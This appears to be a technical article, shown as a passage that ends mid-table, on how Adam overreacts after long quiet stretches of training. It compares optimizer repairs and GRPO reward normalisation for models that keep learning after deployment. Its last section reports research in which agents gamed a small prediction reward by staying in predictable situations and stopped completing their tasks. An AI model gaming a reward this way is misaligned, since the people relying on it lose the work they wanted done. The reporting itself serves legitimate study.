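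In the layer that first processes the image, a jump in this measure preceded 28 of 30 loss spikes by one to eight steps. The estimated probability of a loss spike following such a jump by chance was 1%. Jumps in the other layers did not predict loss spikes, so an operator would have to find out which layers to watch. However, the measure takes little compute, and the trainer can calculate it before changing the weights. The lead time matters more for a deployed model than for one in development, because a system that releases every update immediately could put several damaged versions into service before anyone saw the loss rise.

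Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, found a related pattern in the shallow layers of language models, those nearest the input. Of the four models they trained at Meta, those with 7 and 30 billion weights had no explosive loss spikes, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion had prominent spikes. In the largest model, the shallow layers usually had gradients orders of magnitude smaller than those of the deeper layers, and in four layers the gradients were well below ε. The shallow layers' gradients grew just before a spike and stayed large until the loss came down again, which in most cases took around a dozen steps.

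One explanation starts with shallow layers that have already learned useful features. Their gradients shrink until ε dominates the divisor and the weights practically stop moving. With still weights and large batches, successive gradients are nearly the same, so m and √v become almost equal in magnitude and only ε keeps the steps small. The deeper layers go on changing until some batch requires the shallow ones to change as well. The shallow layers' gradients then rise above ε, and nearly every weight in the layer moves by about the full learning rate at once. This step follows the sign of each gradient but ignores its size, so it can point in almost any direction relative to the one that would reduce the loss. The loss rises, which makes the next gradients larger still and starts a chain reaction.

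These models used a β2 of 0.95, which limits each step to about 1.2 units. The damage came from many weights moving together, so a lower β2 may not be enough to protect a very large model.

Molybog and colleagues also report that when training of PaLM, an earlier language model, hit a spike, its developers went back to a version saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not recur. It also did not appear when they later trained on the skipped batches, so the data was harmful only in combination with the state of the training run at that moment. That state includes the weights as well as Adam's averages, and nobody repeated the largest runs with another optimizer, so the evidence that Adam caused the spikes in these runs is good but circumstantial.

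### A theorem about sudden jumps

Ellis and colleagues approached the problem from reinforcement learning, where the training target keeps changing. They assumed that a weight's gradient had been constant for a very long time and then became k times larger. With ε set to zero, they proved that the step n updates into the new phase is

[β1ⁿ + k(1 − β1ⁿ)] / √[β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ)] units.

For very large k and n = 1, this gives the same limit of 3.16. A tenfold increase is enough to produce a first step of 1.8 units and a peak of about 5.2. A sudden jump late in training resembles a fresh start, but the correction for averages that start at zero has worn off by then because it depends on the number of steps since training began.

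In agents learning to play Craftax-Classic, a survival game, with the widely used algorithm PPO, the overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% after each new batch of experience. Under the theorem, a lasting rise of that size would produce steps of at most 1.27 units, and in the game the gradients soon fell again. The average jump was therefore far too small to cause the worst case. An average over the whole network can hide much larger jumps in the gradients of individual weights, but the experiment does not show how common those are.

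### Spikes that need no new event

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed that a run of small gradients can end in a loss spike even if the loss function stays the same. Their simplest example has one weight, θ, and a loss of ½θ². The gradient is θ, and the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves, is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent, which moves the weight by the learning rate times the gradient, converges smoothly if the learning rate is below 2. Adam failed to converge even with far smaller learning rates, and the loss fell steadily before shooting up.

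As θ approaches zero, the gradients shrink and so does v, which increases the effective learning rate, α/√v. Without momentum, the weight would become unstable once the effective learning rate times the curvature exceeded 2, because each step would then overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than before. Momentum raises this threshold by a factor of (1 + β1)/(1 − β1). With β1 = 0.9, the factor is 19 and the threshold is 38. In the experiments, spikes began when α/√v reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

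The growing gradients should make v rise again and end the instability, but only after a delay. Since v is an average of squared gradients, it rises only when g² is larger than v, and at first the growing gradients are far smaller than the old ones that v reflects. In one run with β2 = 0.99, the weight became unstable at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, and the loss oscillated mildly instead of spiking.

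A network has a different curvature in every direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix that records them, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. For Adam, Bai and colleagues rescale it (a correction that matters only early in training is left out here):

Ĥ = (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · diag(1/(√v + ε)) · H

Training is stable if the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ is below 2/α. Exceeding this threshold does not immediately cause a loss spike, because the loss can still fall in other directions. The predictor therefore uses the curvature along the gradient, gᵀĤg/‖g‖², and signals a spike when this exceeds 2/α. In a small network trained with Adam, the largest eigenvalue rose above 2/α ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient was also above 2/α.

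They found the same pattern in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 10 million weights. Before each of its seven spikes, the second moment of some layers was multiplied by 0.999 at each step, as it would be if their gradients were negligible. Noise made the basic predictor unreliable, so they required it to stay above the line for three steps in a row, and this version matched all seven spikes. But it needs data from the step after the one it classifies, so it is better for diagnosis than for warning. In a language model with 187 million weights, they saw gradients fade in some layers before a spike, and lowering β2 from 0.999 made spikes less frequent.

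The predictor takes a lot of computation for models much larger than 200 million weights, so Wortsman and colleagues' RMS measure is more practical for most deployed language models. The proofs cover only the example with one weight, and the evidence for networks is experimental. Some spikes are harmless or even beneficial. Bai and colleagues classify spikes as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, but have no precise way to tell these types apart.

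Whether a deployed model could spike without a new event depends on how it learns. If every advantage is zero, the loss is flat, and no instability can grow until some feedback arrives. A trainer that teaches a model to reproduce successful answers, like the one Kongsilp ran every night, has a curved loss, so it could in principle become unstable on its own if it carried v over from one night to the next.

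### The rival explanation: sharper valleys

*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) instead explains spikes by the shape of the loss. In this account, regions of lower loss are also more sharply curved. An example is the function (50x + 200)y² − x + 5, a valley whose floor descends and whose walls steepen as x increases. The curvature across the valley is 100x + 400, and gradient descent is stable only while this is below 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.002, the limit is 1,000, so training becomes unstable once x passes 6. The weights then bounce between the walls, the loss rises exponentially, and the steep walls push x back to where the valley is wider.

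Researchers have observed loss spikes in several small networks trained with plain gradient descent. Since that method has no second-moment estimate, a decay in Adam's estimate, v, cannot be necessary for a loss spike.

Bai and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, reply that shape alone cannot explain Adam's spikes. The curvature of ½θ² is the same everywhere, yet the loss spikes with Adam and not with gradient descent. In one of their networks, the ordinary curvature also levelled off early, while the rescaled curvature kept rising as v fell. They accept that both causes probably act together in large models and that separating them is still an open problem.

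The two accounts are compatible, because the stability condition multiplies H by 1/√v and either factor can grow. After a long run of small gradients in a deployed model, a shrinking v is the more likely cause of instability. If the weights have barely moved, the curvature around them changes only if the data does.

### Measurements from reinforcement learning of language models

The studies of spikes above concern models in training, and none involves reinforcement learning of a language model. Two more recent papers measure what Adam encounters during such learning, although also before release. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, gives gradient sizes from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, with most below 10⁻¹⁴. The default settings of a popular training library (β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸) could prevent training from converging, so the developers used β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

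The default ε suits such gradients poorly because it nearly stops ordinary learning without preventing an overreaction to a sudden jump. A weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would move by only a millionth of a unit per step, but if its gradient then jumped to 10⁻⁵, the first step would still be about 3.1 units. With MiniMax's settings, the weight learns at a normal rate and the same jump moves it by 0.45 units. MiniMax does not report whether any single weight's gradient jumps that much.

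*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the values of √v were smaller, and their spread across weights was about 22 times narrower. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match between the momentum and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. MiniMax's developers likewise saw only a weak correlation between successive gradients.

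This affects which calculation above applies. In reinforcement learning, a surprising gradient will usually resemble the isolated event, where the total movement can reach 32 units at the default settings. A run of a dozen similar gradients is more likely in supervised training on users' successful conversations, where a single step could reach 6.6 units.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages of past gradients, performed about as well as AdamW in reinforcement learning. But their main runs lasted only 270 steps. With a β2 of 0.999, v would have fallen by only 24% over that many steps even if every gradient had been zero, so the comparison did not test either optimizer after a long run of small gradients. None of these papers tracks v in a deployed model while its users are silent or satisfied. How far v falls in such a system is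 unknown, but an operator could find out by logging it for each layer.

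## Repairs to the optimizer, tested on game-playing agents and at YouTube

An operator can limit Adam's overreaction in several ways. They can be compared using the earlier example, in which a single gradient of 1 reaches a weight after 10,000 quiet steps. By then the weight's second moment, v, has fallen from 1 to 0.000045. The gradient raises v to 0.00105 and the momentum, m, to 0.1, so plain Adam's first step is 3.1 times the learning rate.

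| Repair | First step | Total movement if no other gradient follows | Largest step if the same gradient keeps arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 31 | 6.6 |
| Full reset | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Counter reset (Adam-Rel) | 0.98 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Equal decay rates of 0.9 | 0.32 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| AMSGrad | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Update clipping, if all weights in the layer behave alike | 0.10 | 28 | 1.0 |

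Only AMSGrad matches the first step of 0.10 units and the total of 1.0 that plain Adam produces without a quiet stretch.

### How each repair works and what it costs

A full reset sets m, v and the step counter to zero. On the next step, Adam's correction for averages that start at zero divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001, which makes both 1, so the weight moves by 1 unit. But the reset also affects weights that had no quiet stretch. An ordinary gradient that would have moved such a weight by 0.10 units now moves it by 1.0, because the reset has erased Adam's record of how large the gradients usually are.

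Ellis and colleagues proposed Adam-Rel, which resets only the step counter and keeps both averages. The correction turns m into 0.1/0.1 = 1 and v into 0.00105/0.001 = 1.05, so the step is 1/√1.05, or 0.98 units. For a weight with an up-to-date v of 1, the corrected v is 1,000 and the step is only 0.03 units. A badly timed counter reset therefore slows learning, whereas a badly timed full reset speeds it up. With a steady gradient, a weight's steps drop from 1 unit to 0.32 at the reset and 0.15 about a dozen steps later, and they are still only 0.8 after 1,000 steps.

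Setting both decay rates to 0.9 makes v decay as quickly as m. The new gradient brings both to 0.1, so the step is 0.1/√0.1, or 0.32 units. Peng and colleagues proved that with equal rates no step can exceed 1 unit. But v then averages over only about ten steps, which makes it a noisy estimate, and 50 quiet steps are enough to produce nearly the full effect.

Bai and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that Adam can fail to converge even on simple problems. Several variants of Adam followed the proof, including AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. That maximum is still 1 here, so the quiet stretch has no effect. However, that maximum never falls, so a single gradient of 1,000 would raise it to about 1,000 and make every later step about 32 times smaller. With plain Adam, v would return to normal within about 10,000 steps.

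Update clipping uses the RMS measure from the previous section, which compares a layer's current gradients with v. Whenever the RMS is above 1, the trainer divides the layer's learning rate by it. Wortsman and colleagues took this rule from the Adafactor optimizer, added it to AdamW, and called the result StableAdamW. If every weight in the layer has had the same quiet stretch, the RMS is 30.9, and clipping reduces the first step from 3.1 units to 3.1/30.9, or 0.10 units.

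The rule has two weaknesses here. First, it is based on the current gradient and doesn't account for the momentum. If the next gradient is zero, the RMS is also zero and the trainer returns to the full learning rate. The momentum is still 0.09 and √v is still 0.032, so the weight moves by 2.8 units on the second step and 28 in total. Shrinking the gradient before it enters the momentum would prevent this. Second, the RMS is an average over a layer. If only one weight in a thousand has previously had gradients near zero, the RMS is about 1.4 and that weight still moves by 2.2 units.

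Raising ε, the constant in Adam's divisor, is simpler. Bai and colleagues eliminated a loss spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 when the spike began. In the example here, this would reduce the first step to 0.76 units but shorten ordinary steps by only 9%. With gradients as tiny as MiniMax's, though, an ε of 0.1 would stop learning. Gradually lowering the learning rate is not reliable either. For their example with one weight and no momentum, Bai and colleagues proved that standard schedules for lowering it cannot keep Adam stable if β2 is close enough to 1.

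### The disagreement over resets

Researchers have tested resets mainly on agents that learn to play Atari games. DQN, a standard algorithm for this, trains a network to predict the future score from each possible move. The targets for these predictions come partly from a frozen copy of the network, which the trainer replaces at fixed intervals. Each replacement suddenly changes the loss, as a change in users' preferences might, except that the trainer knows when it happens.

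Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, applied a full reset at every replacement. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and ran it ten times on each of 12 randomly chosen games. Resets often improved the score at the usual interval of 8,000 steps, and the median score across games was higher at every other interval they tried except one step. (A reset after every step leaves Adam with little more than the sign of each gradient.)

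They argue that the old averages interfere with learning the new problem. The match in direction between the momentum and the current gradient, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.39 just before a replacement to −0.002 just after. The old momentum therefore gave no useful direction, and the agent wasted updates on replacing it. Even resets at random moments helped somewhat.

Ellis and colleagues got a different result with DQN. They trained it on Atari-10, ten games chosen to represent the full collection, with ten runs and a separately tuned learning rate for each method. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance, Adam-Rel scored 65.7%, plain Adam 28.8% and full resets 23.5%.

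Adam-Rel keeps the old averages and still does much better than plain Adam, so the researchers conclude that contamination cannot be the main problem. They argue that the averages contain useful information and that the harm comes from a step counter that no longer corrects for a sudden increase in the gradients.

Their results with the PPO algorithm support this account. PPO trains on each new batch of experience for only a few steps, often 16, so an optimizer that starts from zero each time never builds up good averages. Full resets did much worse than plain Adam in the survival game Craftax-Classic and also lowered scores on Atari. Adam-Rel beat plain Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. Equal decay rates did not improve on plain Adam.

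The two sets of experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Ellis and colleagues ran full resets on Asadi's 12 games, the scores roughly matched those Asadi had published, but plain Adam did much better in their runs than in Asadi's. Different agents, settings and lengths of training could explain much of that gap. Asadi also measured only the direction of the momentum, and old momentum can be useless while v is still a good guide to the size of the gradients.

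For weights that have received almost no gradient for a long time, a full reset and Adam-Rel give almost the same step, because the weights' momentum has faded and their v is nearly zero. The two methods affect the other weights differently, and Adam-Rel seems safer for those because it makes their steps smaller.

That safety depends on keeping the learning rate the same. Ellis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002 with Adam-Rel and 0.00025 with plain Adam for PPO on Atari. At those rates, Adam-Rel's 0.98 units would move the weight by 0.00196, while plain Adam's 3.1 units would move it by 0.00078. An operator who raises the learning rate to make up for the slowdown could cause a larger overreaction than before.

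Resets are harder to time for a deployed model. It may be impossible to tell from a stream of user feedback that a quiet stretch is about to end, and a reset at the start of the stretch would offer no protection 10,000 steps later. A developer could compute the RMS before each update and reset the counter if the RMS is far above 1, though this would miss a few quiet weights in a large layer. Preferences may also change gradually, leaving no right moment for a reset. Ellis and colleagues tried a version of DQN in which the frozen copy changes a little at every step. Adam-Rel still beat plain Adam, but it did worse than it had with sudden replacements.

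### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping is the most common safeguard against large steps. If the gradient's norm (its overall size) exceeds a threshold, the trainer scales the gradient down to that threshold. Clipping would not help in the example above, because the gradient that ends the quiet stretch has an ordinary size. Even a threshold low enough to shrink that gradient tenfold would reduce the first step only from 3.1 to 1.3 units, since v would also grow less.

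Gradient clipping can still help once a spike is under way and gradients become large. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradient clipping with a threshold of 1 removed the instability from their largest image model, but a threshold of 2 did not. Update clipping also removed the instability and gave better accuracy. Update clipping may have worked better there than the example suggests because the model had gradients at every step, so the RMS did not fall to zero and leave the momentum unclipped.

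### Ranking models at YouTube

YouTube's ranking models order a few hundred candidate videos for each user. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Tang, Drori and colleagues (2023) describe models that train on data from oldest to newest, in random batches from a time window that moves forward. Because the data keeps changing, such a model never finishes learning and needs a high learning rate to keep up.

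Training repeatedly became unstable. Sometimes the loss jumped and recovered, usually without lasting harm, but at other times it stayed high and the model became useless. In one run, the model was working normally at step 198,700, its loss was rising at step 198,800, and by step 198,900 its predictions on one task were no better than chance. Engineers checked models before putting them into service, because a broken one would have been catastrophic for users, but these checks could not prevent the wasted training.

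Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to large steps in places where the loss is sharply curved. They suspect that sudden changes in the data create such places. They also suspect that predicting several outcomes at once worsens the problem, because a bad prediction on one task disturbs layers shared with the other tasks, leading to bad predictions on those tasks too. Without any safeguard, their most complex test model diverged in all five runs. It diverged in two of three runs after they removed one task, and in none of three after they removed two. The samples are small, but the results fit the explanation.

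A period of small gradients probably did not contribute to the damage. The models used Adagrad, an optimizer that divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never shrinks, so even thousands of steps with small gradients would not make the next update larger. Tang and colleagues describe small gradients only after the damage. By step 198,900, the gradients in the top shared layer were so small that the model could not recover through further training.

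The case is still relevant to deployed models because ordinary gradient clipping did not solve the problem. Clipping limits the gradient's norm, which combines the gradients of all the weights in a layer and can hide a drastic change in a few of them. In a layer with a million weights whose gradients are all 0.001, the norm is 1. If one gradient grows 500-fold, the norm rises by only 12%. Clipping also limits only the gradient, and the optimizer may still turn a modest gradient into a large step.

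Their replacement, Clippy, limits the step itself and looks at the most extreme weight in each layer. For every weight w with gradient g, Adagrad first computes

G = old G + g²

r = g / √G

Without clipping, the weight would change by η · r, where η is the learning rate. Clippy allows a change of at most 0.5|w| + 0.01, which is half the weight's current size plus a small allowance for weights near zero. It then computes

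σ = the smallest value of (0.5|w| + 0.01) / (η|r|) in the layer, or 1 if that is smaller

new w = w − η · σ · r

Suppose a weight of 0.02 is about to change by 0.1, but the limit on its change is 0.02. Then σ is 0.2, and every step in the layer shrinks to a fifth of its size. One weight with an extreme update can therefore reduce the updates to all the others in the layer.

Tang and colleagues used three simplified ranking models to compare the methods on YouTube data. All three models diverged without a safeguard. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

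| Test model | AUC with gradient clipping | AUC with Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.68% | 71.79% |
| Large | 72.07% | 72.16% |
| Large, with extra layers that combine input features | 72.27% | 72.37% |

Tang and colleagues consider a gain of 0.1 points very significant for these models. Clippy was stable at twice the original learning rate on all three models, while gradient clipping was not on the most complex one. At the original rate, gradient clipping worked on that model too, and it was the best of the older methods. The case against it therefore rests partly on the company's experience with more complex production models. Tang and colleagues report significant stability gains in several of YouTube's ranking models and say that some large ones use Clippy in production, but give no production figures.

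Clippy can also work with Adam, but its thresholds would need to change. The student's assistant has a learning rate of 0.00001, so an overreaction of 3.1 units changes a weight by 0.000031. Clippy allows a change of 0.01 even for a weight of zero, so clipping would never start. Lowering the fixed allowance to 0.00001 and setting the relative allowance to zero would limit every step to one unit.

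### Optimizers with a built-in limit

In 2025, Peng and colleagues built the limit into a new optimizer, S3. It uses equal decay rates and replaces the average of squared gradients with an average of a higher power, which is more sensitive to large gradients. It also gives the latest gradient some extra weight. With a decay rate of 0.95 and third powers, which did well in their image tests, the first step after the quiet stretch would be about 0.21 units.

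They trained a language model with 345 million weights for 50,000 steps and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. S3 reached 4.59 and AdamW 4.78. AdamW needed twice as many steps to reach 4.57. With a model of 7 billion weights, S3 reached 19.69 and AdamW 21.13. S3 rarely had loss spikes, even with a learning rate ten times higher.

Making the decay rates equal, with no other change, moved the smaller model's perplexity only from 4.78 to 4.77. This did not worsen performance there, but most of the improvement came from the other changes and the higher learning rate. As with Adam-Rel, a higher learning rate removes some of the protection. At ten times AdamW's learning rate, S3's limit of 1 unit is as large as 10 of AdamW's units.

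Peng and colleagues also tried capping each of Adam's steps at 1 unit. This made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them, whereas equal decay rates did. Momentum may explain why some spikes remained. In the example with a single gradient, the weight could still move about 21 units in total under the cap, because momentum would produce 11 steps of 1 unit, followed by smaller steps adding up to about 10 units.

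Their measurements are somewhat reassuring for deployed models, which usually train at low learning rates. Most of AdamW's loss spikes came early in training, when the learning rate was high. Around step 40,000, some weights still made very large steps relative to the learning rate, but the loss did not spike.

*Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) proposes scaling each gradient before it enters the momentum. It proves that this bounds the response to a sudden large gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. Adam's response is also bounded if β2 is greater than β1², which is 0.81 at the default β1. If β2 is lower, a large gradient fades from v, the running average of squared gradients, faster than from the momentum, and the later steps can grow. An operator who lowers β2 so that a period of small gradients fades from v sooner should therefore keep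 it well above 0.81.

A limit that holds for any gradient can still be too high, and applying Adam's scaling before the momentum does not by itself solve the problem studied here. After 10,000 quiet steps, the scaling would turn a gradient of 1 into 30.9. A tenth of that would enter the momentum, so the first step would again be 3.1 units.

### Saving the optimizer's state between updates

A trainer that runs for a few minutes at a time must either save m and v between runs or reset them to zero. Mitra (2026) found in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* that pausing training is harmless if the trainer saves everything. A small language model trained with AdamW reached a perplexity of 24.86 with or without pauses. When the trainer discarded m and v at each pause and then raised the learning rate gradually, perplexity was 25.61 with frequent short pauses and 25.21 with long ones.

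One condition is that the learning-rate schedule is based on training steps, not calendar time. Otherwise, the rate would keep falling while the student is on holiday. Mitra also tried shrinking the momentum as if each pause had been a series of steps with zero gradients, but this made the result slightly worse.

Discarding the optimizer's state has other drawbacks. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without it. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) repeatedly retrained tiny networks on changing data, and needed about one-ninth as many passes through the data when it carried over Adam's averages. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026), however, trained one adapter on a series of tasks and deliberately reset AdamW before each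 task while keeping the weights.

None of these experiments included a long run of near-zero gradients before the pause, the case where saving the state could do harm. If the student approved every answer for 10,000 updates, saving v would leave the danger unchanged. Mitra's tests with changing data do not settle the question. On one kind of change, discarding the state scored half a point higher than saving it, but that is not much more than the variation between runs, and the experiment used an optimizer without a second moment.

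As a compromise, *Task Vector Descent* (2026) blends the old and new values of m, √v and the step counter after each round of training, using the same proportions as for the weights. With equal proportions, a round of 10,000 quiet steps would reduce √v from 1 to about 0.5 instead of 0.007, and the next gradient would move the weight by 0.20 units. But the protection weakens with each further quiet round, and after five such rounds the next gradient would move the weight by 2.2 units.

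Storage is a reason to discard the state of a large model, because m and v together take up twice as much space as the weights at the same precision. An adapter with a million weights needs only about 8 megabytes for both averages at the usual four bytes per number, so an operator could save them for every student. For larger models, *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) compresses the averages only where this would barely change the next update for any gradient within a set range, and stores the rest exactly. This test is sensible because a small rounding error in a tiny v can greatly change the step.

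The saved averages also have to match the weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rewrote the weights of a 31-million-parameter language model while leaving its behaviour practically unchanged, then continued training with the old averages. The final perplexity was 0.056 higher than without the change, and just as high when only half the layers had outdated averages. The difference was small, but a release gate that tests only the model's answers would not have detected the mismatch at the time of the change.

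A mismatch could do more damage after a rollback. If an operator notices the first step of 3.1 units and restores the old weights but leaves the optimizer running, the momentum from that event can still push the restored weight by another 28 units. Also restoring the old m and v removes this momentum but brings back the v of 0.000045, so the next gradient of ordinary size would cause the same overreaction. Resetting the step counter after the rollback would reduce that first step to 0.98 units if the gradient arrives on the next update.

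## Reinforcement learning when almost every attempt fails

The trainer turns rewards into advantages before the optimizer receives a gradient, and that calculation can also amplify the effect of a rare event. The risk is greatest when nearly every attempt earns the same reward, as on maths problems that a model almost never solves.

### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement-learning method for language models. It first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model attempts the same prompt several times, and a checker usually gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each attempt's advantage is then

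advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one attempt in 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or 0.24. The success therefore has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, and each failure has an advantage of −0.26.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the group's update | Strength without the division |
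|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved the result behind the last two columns in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group's update points from its average failure towards its average success, and the update's strength equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. So although a lone success has a large advantage, its group pushes the model only half as hard as an evenly split group does.

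The bigger problem is that the update depends heavily on one attempt. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one attempt succeeds, no other successes average out its peculiarities. If the correct solution happened to begin with a joke, the update encourages the joke along with the reasoning. *TRiMS* (2026) notes that the squared advantages in any group with both successes and failures add up to the number of attempts. With one success, chance differences between attempts therefore affect the update about as much as they would with eight, but the useful part of the update is only half as strong.

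By the same arithmetic, a lone failure among 15 successes gets −3.87. A deployed assistant whose users are mostly satisfied is closer to this case.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 provide no learning signal.

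Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using solve rates from 64 attempts at each by an 8-billion-weight model. They calculated that 44% of problems would give no gradient with groups of 8, and 32% with groups of 16. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reported that in a real training run with groups of 8, the share of steps with no gradient rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late in training. The share can rise as a model improves, because problems it solves on every attempt give no gradient, just like problems it fails on every attempt.

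The weights can still move when the advantages are zero. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, considers a task with one valid answer in 256 attempts, where about 97% of groups of 8 contain no success. Yang lists both Adam's leftover momentum and AdamW's weight decay as causes of drift during steps with zero advantages. The decay seems minor at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, because 10,000 steps would shrink the weights by 0.1%.

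Some variants of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from a reference version. *EP-GRPO* notes that in steps without any reward signal, the update comes only from this penalty. The gradients in those steps are therefore not exactly zero.

### A running reward scale

GRPO computes its standard deviation from the current group alone, so a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87 however many successes came in the previous month. Other methods normalise with running averages, which change during a period with few or no successes.

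van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed such a method for Atari games, where a reward might be 1 in one game and 1,600 in another. Their method, Pop-Art, normalises the values that a network learns to predict, but the same formulas work for rewards. For each new reward Y, the trainer computes

μ = (1 − β) · (old μ) + β · Y

ν = (1 − β) · (old ν) + β · Y²

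normalised reward = (Y − μ) / √(ν − μ²)

After a long run of zeros, the averages μ and ν are both practically zero. With β = 0.001, each average keeps 99.9% of its old value, so a reward of Y makes μ equal to 0.001Y and ν equal to 0.001Y². Y cancels out in the normalisation, so a reward of any size becomes √999, or about 32 standard deviations. A first complaint after a long run of identical approvals would get −32. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalised reward can never exceed this size, which is √((1 − β)/β) in general.

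The effect builds up fairly quickly. Suppose 10% of rewards used to be 1 and the rest 0. An ordinary success is then worth 3.0 standard deviations. After 1,000 zeros, a success is worth 5.1, and after 5,000 it is worth 24. If the student's assistant updated its reward scale after every answer, 5,000 zeros would take 313 batches of 16. Adam's second moment would fall by only 27% over that many steps, so the reward scale could become dangerous much sooner than the optimizer.

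The limit holds only if the trainer updates the averages before normalising. With the old averages, a reward of 1 after 10,000 zeros would become about 470. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) updated the network before the averages and set a minimum of 0.0001 on the divisor to prevent numerical problems. A minimum that low would still let a reward of 1 become 10,000. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) used a minimum of 0.001. To prevent an overreaction, the minimum has to be close to the usual standard deviation. In this example, a minimum of 0.3 would keep the first success at 3.3.

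Giving every past reward equal weight makes the problem worse, because β then shrinks as the history grows. The first reward after 10,000 zeros would be 100 standard deviations from the mean.

Clipping helps only if it is applied after rewards are normalised. DQN clipped raw rewards to between −1 and 1, which would make no difference here because normalisation cancels out the size of the reward. Clipping the normalised reward at 5 would reduce 32 to 5. It would also erase the differences between rewards above the limit, but this hardly matters when users can only approve or disapprove.

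GRPO and PPO also clip changes in probability. Once a word's probability has risen by a set proportion, commonly 20%, they stop pushing it higher. As *DAPO* (2025) explains, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before this limit applies. But the limit has no effect on the first update from fresh data, because no probabilities have changed yet. It therefore gives almost no protection when a trainer makes one update per batch, as the one for the student's assistant does.

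### How the reward scale and Adam could combine

A stretch without successes could enlarge the update from the next success twice, first through the reward scale and then through Adam's shrunken second moment. This is an inference from the two sets of formulas. Yang derives how both of Adam's averages decay during steps with zero gradients, but does not measure the step that follows the next success.

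In the earlier example, the weight's gradients used to have a size of 1, but the reward scale could make the new gradient ten times larger.

| Quiet steps | First step with an ordinary gradient (units) | First step with a tenfold gradient (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After 1,000 quiet steps, the two effects nearly multiply, making the step about 15 times its normal size. After 10,000 quiet steps, the reward scale adds almost nothing because Adam's first step is already close to its limit of 3.16 units.

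Runs this long without any signal happen only when successes are very rare. With 16 attempts per batch, an average of 1,000 silent batches between successes means about one success in 16,000 attempts. Larger batches, such as those Cursor uses, make a silent batch less likely. Skipping silent batches keeps Adam's second moment from shrinking, but the trainer must also leave their identical rewards out of the running scale.

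### When a minor reward takes over

Trainers often add small rewards for things like correct formatting. If every attempt fails at the main task, only these small rewards differ between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them as much weight as differences in the main reward would get.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this in 74 preregistered training runs, many of them in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents made four attempts at each task and earned 10 points for a success. They also got a small reward, scaled by 0.1, when their predictions of what they would see next became more accurate. In groups where all four attempts failed, the division turned advantages of about ±0.1 into ±5 to ±9. (They could get this large because the software pooled up to 200 individual steps per group.)

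The agents learned to stay in predictable situations. Their predictions became perfect, and they stopped completing tasks.

| Training method (model with 4 billion weights) | Success rate near the end of training |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
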